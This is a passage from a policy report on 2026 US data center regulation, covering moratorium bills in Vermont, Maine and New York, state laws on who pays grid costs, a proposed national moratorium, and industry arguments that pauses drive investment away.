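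Americans for Prosperity, which had also opposed LD 307, said H.727 would have meant "endless permitting, costly mandates, and punitive fees." The business argument against H.727 was much the same as the one against Maine's pause. Adam Aguirre of the Conservation Law Foundation said some data centers use more power than all of Vermont and asked why residents should bear the burden. Vermont's experience shows that dropping the moratorium does not guarantee a governor's signature.

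### Cost rules and other measures

Elsewhere, states were more willing to regulate data centers than to pause them. By one count, 16 states had enacted 30 data center laws in 2026, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026). The North Dakota Legislature describes several that deal with electricity costs:

| State | Applies to | Main requirement |
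|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 150 MW or more | Contract must recover the added cost of service and benefit other customers |
| Oklahoma | 75 MW or more | Separate tariff and terms of at least 10 years |
| South Dakota | 10 MW or more | Data center repays costs even if it leaves or cuts its load |
| Florida | Large-scale data centers | No shifting of data center costs to homes and small businesses |
| Tennessee | Existing and proposed data centers | Owner pays the full cost of needed infrastructure |

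Moratorium bills failed in both Oklahoma and South Dakota. Legislators there evidently shared some of the worries about electric bills but preferred laws that decide who pays the costs. These laws address new lines and stranded assets more directly than regional power prices.

No second state appears to have adopted a moratorium on data center permits since July. Texas came closest by halting new grid connections for data centers pending an audit by its grid operator, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). For a developer that needs grid power, this could have a similar effect to New York's order. Pennsylvania instead enacted what its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation." In September, California legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom seven bills that would increase oversight while letting the industry keep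 growing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom* (2026).

Most pauses have come from local governments, including towns in Maine. McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions by August.

On March 25, also before Maine's vote, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the first proposal in Congress for a national moratorium. It would halt construction nationwide until Congress passed a law on AI safety and jobs. S&P Global (2026) thought its sweep and vagueness suggested "theatrics." Two House bills from November are more modest. One would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The other, from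 two Democrats and two Republicans, is meant to strengthen communities' position when a data center is proposed nearby (Congressman Sam Liccardo, *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development*, 2026).

### The industry's response

Industry groups seemed more alarmed by New York's pause than by Maine's bill. The day after Hochul signed the pause, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that AI advocates feared it would embolden Democrats across the country to add restrictions. The groups had reason to take New York's pause more seriously, since it was in force and many more projects were waiting there than in Maine.

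Their arguments resembled those made in Maine. Before the order, Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State had said S10642's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would harm the economy, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. He objected to the permanent rules as well as the pause. Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's pipe trades union association, objected only to the pause, because his members would lose a year of construction work.

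Guild Ventures, which wants to build a 180-megawatt data center in Albany, was more conciliatory. It said it supported proper regulation and called its own design a model for others, Electronics360 reported. With its project on hold, the company has an obvious interest in appearing cooperative, but its statement suggests that some companies would accept rules if they could keep building.

Companies have also promised to pay for the grid costs they cause, including through a federal pledge that widened in July 2026. Such promises could make fair contracts easier to negotiate, but they protect ratepayers only if a contract or tariff makes them enforceable.

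The warning that projects will move is harder to assess. Justin Wilcox of Upstate United, a business group, said New York's pause could push investment and jobs to more welcoming states. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the halted development at $10 billion, and McGuireWoods estimated that local restrictions nationwide had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. Both figures cover delayed or blocked projects, not projects that moved. Developers often propose more sites than they build, so some of that money might never have been spent.

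Neither Maine nor New York has a well-documented case of a pause driving a project away. Showing that would require tracing a project from one state to another and ruling out other reasons for the move, such as cheaper power. Sentinel left Jay after LD 307 had failed, and the mill's owner filed for new data center permits five months later.
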